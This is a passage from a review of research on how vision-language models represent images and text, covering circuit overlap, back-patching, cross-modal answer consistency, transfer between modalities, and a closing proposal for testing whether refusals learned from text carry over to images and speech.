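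The shared components could also be the most important ones. The overlap counts every component equally, so the 12 per cent that the question parts share might account for much of their effect, with the rest adding little. Swapping only the components that the two circuits don't share would help to distinguish these explanations.

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, gives some support for redundancy. It reports that the model needed groups of 35 to 91 heads that ranked highly on two datasets, provided the ranking used attention from the whole question instead of the last token. Removing random subsets of 9 to 29 of these heads had no detectable effect. The other heads may have compensated, or the effect may have been too small to measure.

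### Why overlap depends on the method

The number of components a researcher selects can change the overlap considerably. In the same study of Qwen3-VL-8B, the two datasets had the same top-ranked head. The overlap fell to 33 per cent for roughly the top three to eight heads, then rose and levelled off at 80 to 85 per cent from about the top 40 onwards. A figure such as 18 per cent could therefore change with a different cutoff, although these rankings used attention, not attribution patching.

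*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranks all 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by how well they locate an image in a long input, and again by how well they locate a number in text. No head was in the top ten for both. The best head for images ranked 118th for text, and the best head for text ranked 137th for images, so each was in the top 12 per cent for the other modality. These heads therefore look specialised if only the top ten are compared, but most look shared if the list is extended to 150. The two tests also differed in format and scoring, so modality may not be the only reason the rankings differ.

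Other studies have found both specialised and shared attention heads. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that heads important for visual tasks attend mainly to image tokens and those for recalling knowledge attend mainly to text, but that some attend to both. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) examines cases where an image and its caption disagree. In Qwen2.5-VL, strengthening certain "router" heads made the model more likely to report whichever source the question asked about. Other heads favoured the image or the caption regardless of the question. The researchers report only the heads with the clearest effects, so the study doesn't show how common each kind is.

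### Moving image states to earlier layers

Because the data parts were not interchangeable, Nikankin and colleagues examined the image tokens for the cause of the accuracy gap. At each layer, they compared every image token with its most similar token in the text version and averaged the cosine similarities. The average rose with depth, though in Gemma 3 it was high through most of the model. They suggest that image tokens become similar to text too late, after the question's tokens have taken information from them. Because they compared tokens only within the same layer, they could have missed an earlier match of the kind that Krojer and colleagues found.

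The researchers tried to correct the delay with back-patching, which requires no training. For Gemma 3's counting task, they ran the model on an image and stored the image tokens' hidden states from around layer 36. They then ran the same prompt again, replacing the image tokens' hidden states around layer 5 with the stored ones. The question's tokens could then draw on more fully processed image tokens from an early layer onward.

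The table gives the gain in accuracy on images in percentage points, with the original gap between text and images in brackets.

| Task | Qwen2-VL | Pixtral | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 4.2 (8.4) | 1.3 (none) | 2.9 (15.9) |
| Spatial order | 0.6 (12.6) | 4.0 (none) | 1.5 (30.1) |
| Factual recall | 0.3 (5.4) | 2.4 (38.4) | 1.8 (14.2) |
| Sentiment | 2.1 (4.8) | 17.8 (28.6) | 5.5 (6.1) |

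The average gain over all five tasks was 4.6 points, which implies about 8 points for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues report that back-patching closed 32 per cent of the accuracy gap between text and images on average. Where images had lower accuracy than text, it closed 44 to 90 per cent of the gap on sentiment, but only 5 to 13 per cent on spatial order and factual recall. They suggest that recognising people and landmarks may also require better processing at the question's tokens.

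The gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best. For a model with 40 layers, they would have tried more than a thousand combinations, and some will do well by chance, especially in small tests. Qwen2-VL's gain on counting, for example, amounts to about 16 more correct answers on 383 images. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about images, the gains were 3.2 points for Qwen2-VL, 4.0 for Pixtral and 4.6 for Gemma 3. These gains are less likely to be due to chance, though the researchers searched for the best layers there too.

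Back-patching also gives the image tokens extra processing, since they pass through some layers twice. To check whether the gain came from this or from similarity to text, the researchers also back-patched the text prompts. Text gained less than images in about 79 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence against extra processing as the cause, because text had less room to improve. Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3 already answered at least 99 per cent of the text arithmetic correctly. On factual recall, text gained more than images in over half of the settings for both models.

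Repeating the procedure usually lowered accuracy, so more processing does not always help. The researchers attribute this to hidden states that differ more and more from those the layers were trained on. The best source layers were not always late. In the 28-layer Qwen2-VL, the best settings for arithmetic and factual recall used states from around layer 11. Back-patching can improve answers about images, but the gain may come from a mixture of better timing, extra processing and a favourable choice of layers.

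### Tracing an image of Mars to the word

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced how the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 produces individual answers. Their circuits consist of features instead of heads and neurons, and each circuit explains the model's answer to a single prompt instead of its behavior across a whole task.

To obtain the features, they trained a transcoder for each feed-forward network. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the network's output from its input instead of reconstructing a hidden state. It uses at most 48 features at a time. The researchers then held the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed at their values for the prompt, so that the contributions to each feature could simply be added:

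contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of its path to the later one

This produces a graph of up to thousands of features, running from the image tokens to the answer. To make the graph readable, the researchers grouped features with similar functions by hand.

When the model was given a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", general visual features for planets activated more specific ones, which then activated a joint feature for the planet's appearance and the word "Mars". This joint feature contributed most to the answer. Features that combined visual and verbal meaning appeared only from around layer 20 of 34. Visual features for planets also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither.

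Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those they had found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer then changed to Earth. This supports the traced path, but both sets of features came from images, so the experiment did not test whether features from the written word "Mars" could replace the visual ones.

The late merging is broadly consistent with the results of Nikankin and colleagues. If images and text have separate features through much of the network, the components that process them should differ, while those that produce the answer can overlap more. But the studies divide the model differently, one by token position and the other by layer, and Yang and colleagues did not trace matching text prompts to measure the overlap. Wybitul and colleagues also found a match between words and images at layer 1 of the same model. A transcoder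 could miss such an early match if it gives a concept separate features for images and text, as some sparse autoencoders do.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also traces circuits, for captions. It finds that nouns and adjectives that describe the image depend on a few relevant image regions. This helps locate the visual evidence for a word, but it doesn't show whether the model would use the same circuit for a text description.

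Yang and colleagues gave a model an image of "1 + 2" and found visual features for the result, "3", in the middle layers and features for mathematical operations in higher layers. They suggest that the model calculates partly with visual features, but acknowledge that they often cannot tell whether a feature helps calculate a result or only represents it. Their method also depends on human judgement, and they applied it to selected examples in one model. Tracing the same calculation as typed text and as an image would show whether the two paths join before or after the model works out the answer.

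## How shared representations affect generalisation across data types

A model that represents a chess position the same way in a picture and in text should choose the same move in both cases. In two benchmarks from 2025, however, models often changed their answers when only the format of a problem changed. Training experiments give mixed results on transfer between data types. In one, training on images greatly improved a model's performance on text. In another, a model could not name a zebra in a photograph, although its vision and language parts could each handle zebras separately.

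### The same problem as a diagram and as text

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, took problems from four fields that have standard notations in both text and images. A chess position can be given as a line of letters and digits or a picture of the board, a molecule as a string of symbols or a diagram, a tune as plain-text notation or sheet music, and a network as a table of ones and zeros or a drawing of dots and lines. The two forms match far more exactly than a photograph and its caption, with small exceptions such as castling rights, which chess notation records but a picture of the board cannot show. They gave 21 models 3,200 multiple-choice questions, each as text, as an image and in both forms together.

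| Model | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with images | Same answer to both | Same answer expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 63.2% | 62.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7% | 65.3% | 63.0% | 53.9% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 82.7% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.7% | 47.5% | 44.7% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 28.9% | 33.0% | 28.7% | 25.4% |

The last column is the agreement to expect if a model's answers to the two versions were independent. With four options, and accuracies of p for text and q for images, it is

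pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/3

The first term covers questions the model gets right both times, and the second covers those where it chooses the same wrong option twice by chance. Tang and colleagues use a version with a single accuracy for both formats and conclude that most models are much closer to this baseline than to perfect agreement.

A model that is more accurate in one format than the other cannot agree perfectly across the two. GPT-5's accuracy gap of 17.2 points limits its agreement to 82.8 per cent, and its actual score is about a third of the way from chance to that limit. Agreement above chance could also arise without shared representations, because some questions are easier than others in both formats. The newest of these models date from August 2025, so current ones may score differently.

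The accuracy gap between text and images varies greatly by field. GPT-5 scored 80.6 per cent on music with text and 34.3 per cent with images, but on chess it scored 71.0 per cent with text and 74.6 per cent with images. Tang and colleagues suggest that tokenizers lower accuracy on text in chess and chemistry by splitting the notation at meaningless points. Their evidence is weak. When they corrected how Qwen2.5-VL-72B split the chess notation, its accuracy stayed at 54 per cent, perhaps because it had not trained on the corrected tokens. In chemistry, 19 of the 21 models still did better with text.

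Models also misread the images. In drawings of networks, they made severe errors when the boundary between two image patches fell near a point where lines crossed. Low agreement on SEAM therefore does not show that models reason differently about content they have read correctly.

### Consistency when the model can read the image

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, controlled for misreading. They turned typed questions into pictures of the same text and asked 15 models to transcribe them. They then compared each model's answers on the questions it had transcribed perfectly. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to the typed, pictured and mixed versions of 90.7 per cent of these questions, but Phi-4 did so for only 14.9 per cent. Including the misread questions changed no model's rate by more than 1.6 points, so misreading explains little of the inconsistency.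 Some of it may come from badly formatted answers, which the researchers counted as wrong.

On SEAM, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three conditions for only 58.4 per cent of questions. A picture of a sentence keeps the sentence's words in order, whereas a chessboard has no words. The questions that van Sprang and colleagues used were also easier for GPT-5-mini, and a model that answers nearly every question correctly will nearly always give the same answer across conditions.

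Most models did better with typed questions. To rule out memorised text as the cause, the researchers wrote new systems of equations. They conclude from the results that models inherently perform better with text, but six of the 15 models scored higher when these equations were shown as images. A small InternVL3 model solved 33.3 per cent of them as images and 14.0 per cent as text.

In the same study, typed and pictured versions of the same question had more similar vectors than non-matching pairs did, and models with a larger difference in similarity between matching and non-matching pairs answered more consistently. Shared representations could explain this, but more capable models might have both properties for other reasons. Nikankin and colleagues' back-patching experiments came closer to testing cause and effect.

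### A text skill that improved with image training

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) found that some vision-language models are better than the language models they came from at finding facts in long texts. In one task, a text lists what food each person likes and where they live, and the model has to say where the person who likes oranges lives. Qwen3-VL averaged 63.5 per cent over texts of different lengths, compared with 48.2 per cent for Qwen3. The improvement was 5.4 points in the Qwen2.5 generation and only 0.2 in Qwen2.

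To find the cause, the researchers trained a small transformer with 12 layers on a simpler task. The model reads a list such as "red circle, green triangle", then a second list that assigns an item to each shape. When asked about "red", it has to find the red shape and then that shape's item. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned the task from text alone, with up to eight shapes.
2. Pictures of coloured shapes replaced the first list. A frozen, pretrained encoder converted them into tokens.
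3. The model trained on a mixture of 20 per cent image versions and 80 per cent text versions, still with at most eight shapes.

The researchers then tested the model on text lists of up to 32 shapes. On lists longer than those in training, accuracy averaged 37.2 per cent after the first stage and 69.5 per cent after the third.

Buzeta and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the model links a colour to its shape. After training on text alone, the model used positional binding. For example, it located "red" in the third pair and then retrieved the third shape. This shortcut works for short lists but fails at positions beyond those in training. Symbolic binding matches by content instead of position, so it can work at any length. The researchers argue that pictures made the shortcut useless and forced the model to match content, because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture.

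Researchers tested the explanation by patching. Suppose one prompt lists "red circle, green triangle", another lists "green triangle, red circle", and both ask about red. The researchers copy a hidden state from the second prompt's run into the first's. The model will now give the triangle's item if that state encodes "the second pair", but will still give the circle's item if it encodes "the red one". In the final layer, the text-only model relied almost entirely on position, while the image-trained model relied mainly on content.

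Images also take up many more tokens than short lists, so practice with longer sequences might have helped. When the researchers inserted meaningless tokens between the pairs during text training, accuracy on long lists reached 57.5 per cent. Sequence length therefore explains part of the gain, but probably not all of it. The image-trained model's accuracy rose to 83.6 per cent when its training also included such tokens. Other differences in training, such as the temporary switch to a much smaller set of colours and shapes, could also have contributed.

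The evidence from the released Qwen models is weaker. In all three generations, the vision-language model used a higher ratio of symbolic to positional binding than the language model did. But this ratio rose more in Qwen2 than in Qwen2.5, even though Qwen2's retrieval barely improved. Developers may also do more than add images when they turn a language model into a vision-language model.

The skill that carried over was a procedure for linking pieces of information. The study does not test whether a picture of a red circle and the words "red circle" have similar vectors, so it is stronger evidence for shared processing than for similar representations. Gains can also carry over from text to other modalities. For example, reinforcement learning on typed questions improved answers to spoken ones. But transfer can also be harmful, and Buzeta and colleagues cite work in which image training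 weakened mathematical reasoning in some LLaVA-style models.

### Whether a linear map can connect images and text

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that image and text representations differ for a reason that larger models cannot remove. Let vᵢ be one model's vector for concept i, and wᵢ another model's vector for the same concept. They prove that a linear map from every vᵢ to its wᵢ exists exactly when, for all numbers aᵢ,

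Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ = 0 implies Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ = 0

If zebra = horse + stripes in the first model, for example, the same equation has to hold in the second. Analogies are a special case of such equations, since "king is to queen as man is to woman" means king − queen = man − woman.

The researchers tested 15,455 analogies between 746 concepts. For vision models, they used the average of several photographs as the vector for each concept. For the example above, they computed queen − king + man and checked whether "woman" was among the ten nearest vectors. Every text-embedding model succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the analogies, while every vision model succeeded on fewer than 45 per cent. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that no linear map between the two modalities preserves the concepts.

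The theorem is sound, but this test does not establish that conclusion. The theorem concerns exact equations, and analogies between real vectors are only approximate. In a space of 768 dimensions, the width of a common vision model, 746 vectors can be linearly independent, meaning that no combination of them gives zero unless every coefficient is zero. An exact linear map then exists whatever the other model's vectors are. Such a map might work like a lookup table and fail on any new concept, so testing whether a map generalises is more useful than testing whether one exists.

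The direction of the map also matters, because a representation with more information can map linearly onto one with less even when the reverse is impossible. Gideoni and colleagues give an example in which four concepts have the vectors 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model, and (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2) in another. No linear map leads from the first set to the second, because 4 is four times 1 but (4, 2) is not four times (1, 1). In the other direction, a linear map only has to keep the first number of each pair. Analogies that hold in text but fail in images are evidence against a linear map from text to images, but most vision-language models need a map from images to text.

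The researchers also compared the cosine similarity of two COCO images with that of their captions. Two city scenes, for example, had a similarity of 0.96 as images and 0.44 as captions. Compared with the typical difference between two text-embedding models' scores, the difference was 3.3 times as large between DINOv3 and a text-embedding model, and 10.9 times as large between DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder, although both of those process images. The measure evidently depends on how each model spreads out its vectors, so it cannot show that the type of data causes the mismatch.

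### Recognising a zebra without captioned examples

Gideoni and colleagues predict that a vision-language model will fail on concepts missing from its paired training data if its image and text representations don't match. To test this, they connected vision models trained to classify images with separately trained language models. They removed image–text pairs involving certain concepts, such as zebras, pizzas and umbrellas, then tested the models on images of those concepts.

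| Model | Recognition without paired examples | Recognition with the full data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that matches images with text | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The vision models could already classify these objects, and LLaVA's language model could still answer questions about them in text. More powerful connecting networks did not help the small models much. Given photographs of zebras, LLaVA described one as a giraffe and another as a "black and white striped giraffe". The second answer suggests that some of the animal's features carried over, but not its name.

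The results match the prediction, but another possible explanation is that a limited set of image–text pairs does not determine the right map, even if one exists. The choice of vision model may matter too, because training to sort images into fixed classes does little to make a model place zebras near horses. By contrast, Murphy and Brostow's rotation worked for "dog" and "elephant" even though they left both words out when they computed it. But their vision-language model had probably been trained on captioned pictures of both animals, which made the test easier.

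A few paired examples may correct much of the failure. The researchers' first filter missed about 20 pairs that used the spelling "tooth brush", and LLaVA recognised toothbrushes much more often when its training data included them. This makes gaps in the paired data a more immediate concern for developers than an imperfect mapping between images and text.

Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their vision model. Those whose vision model had a higher mutual k-nearest-neighbour score with the language model tended to do better on four benchmarks of common failures, such as miscounting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On two visual reasoning benchmarks, the correlation between score and performance was close to zero. They take this difference as evidence that higher scores do not simply reflect better vision models.

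That control is only partly convincing, because a correlation can also vanish when every model does badly on a test. Of the 37 vision models, 26 had been fine-tuned for other purposes, including narrow ones such as detecting watermarks, and this fine-tuning could have damaged their general features and lowered both scores. The result resembles the correlation Shukor and Cord found between their alignment score and benchmark results. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that better alignment would correct the failures.

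### What the mismatch implies for larger models

Gideoni and colleagues reason that larger models will have the same mismatch because it comes from the data. This is a good argument against identical representations. If a caption contains only the word "green", no model can recover the exact shade from it. But Huh and colleagues allowed for this in the weaker version of their hypothesis, in which the amount of shared information limits how closely representations match. Gideoni and colleagues accept that such partial convergence probably occurs.

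Models could keep converging until they reach that limit, and the experiments do not show how close current models are to it. Some results suggest they could still converge further. Larger vision models did slightly better on the analogies, and LLaVA recognised far more of the missing concepts than the small captioning model. LLaVA still recognised 19.6 per cent when the researchers asked for only the main object, to check whether it was guessing from context, such as naming a toothbrush because the picture showed a bathroom. A stricter filter roughly halved the rate, so leaked examples may account for part of the advantage.

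The limit also depends on how much the text describes. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions improve the match between image and text representations up to a point. Short COCO captions therefore make the difference between the modalities look larger than it is, but more detailed captions do not eliminate it. There is strong evidence that image and text representations will not become identical at any scale, but it doesn't show that they will stop becoming more similar.

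### When similarity predicts performance

Similarity between representations is useful only if the modalities contain the same information about the task. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, tested this with artificial data. They built two inputs,

x₁ = [r, u₁] and x₂ = φ([r, u₂])

where r is information that both contain, u₁ and u₂ are unique to one input each, and φ is a transformation that makes the second input look different without losing information. The correct answer depended on a fixed number of features. The researchers varied how many of these came from r and how many from u₁ and u₂, then trained a separate network on each input.

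When all the relevant features were shared, networks with more similar representations (measured by CKA) also performed better. As more of the relevant features became unique, the highest similarity networks reached fell, and the correlation between similarity and performance typically approached zero, though it was negative in some runs. Deeper networks performed better throughout, so similarity was not necessary for improvement. This makes sense because a network that needs u₁ has to represent something the other network never receives.

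The researchers found a similar pattern with DINOv2 and large language models on Wikipedia images and captions. To reduce the shared information, they deleted characters from the captions and replaced pixels with noise. At 5 per cent corruption, language models that predicted text better also matched DINOv2 more closely, but at 45 per cent this relationship had largely disappeared. But this is a poor test of unique information, because random noise differs between modalities without adding anything useful, and missing letters may affect some language models more than others.

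In real datasets, the correlation between the similarity of representations and performance varied widely. When the task was to identify a digit from an image and a recording of the same digit, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.97 for the two networks. On four datasets about emotion, humour and sarcasm in videos, they ranged from −0.38 to 0.53. A speaker's words, face and tone of voice can each reveal something different, so a network that ignored those differences would lose useful information.

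*To Align or Not to Align* (2025) tests how alignment affects performance, rather than only correlating the two, by rewarding similar representations during training and varying the strength of the reward. When the modalities contained a mixture of shared and unique information, performance peaked at a certain reward strength and fell with further alignment. When most of the information was unique to one modality, similarity kept rising without a matching improvement in performance.

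These results seem to conflict with those from the 37 LLaVA models, since photographs contain many details that captions omit. The difference may arise because Tjandrasuwita and colleagues trained networks that worked independently, whereas LLaVA's language model has to use the vision model's output. A vision model whose structure resembles the language model's may be easier to connect to it, even if each also represents things the other does not.

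### Refusals learned from text

The same question arises when a developer uses typed examples to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, then releases a model that also accepts images and speech. None of the experiments above measured refusals. Consistent answers to mathematics questions do not establish consistent refusals, because the two may depend on different features or layers.

The training studies also give no firm basis for a prediction. The shapes experiment shows that a procedure learned in one modality can carry over to another, but the zebra experiment shows that a model can fail to connect an image with a concept it handles well in text. A sound test would compare refusal rates for matched requests in text, images and speech, and check separately that the model understood each request. Without that check, a failure to understand a harmful request could be mistaken for a refusal.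 The test would also need harmless requests in each format, to detect a model that refuses most images whether or not the request is harmful.
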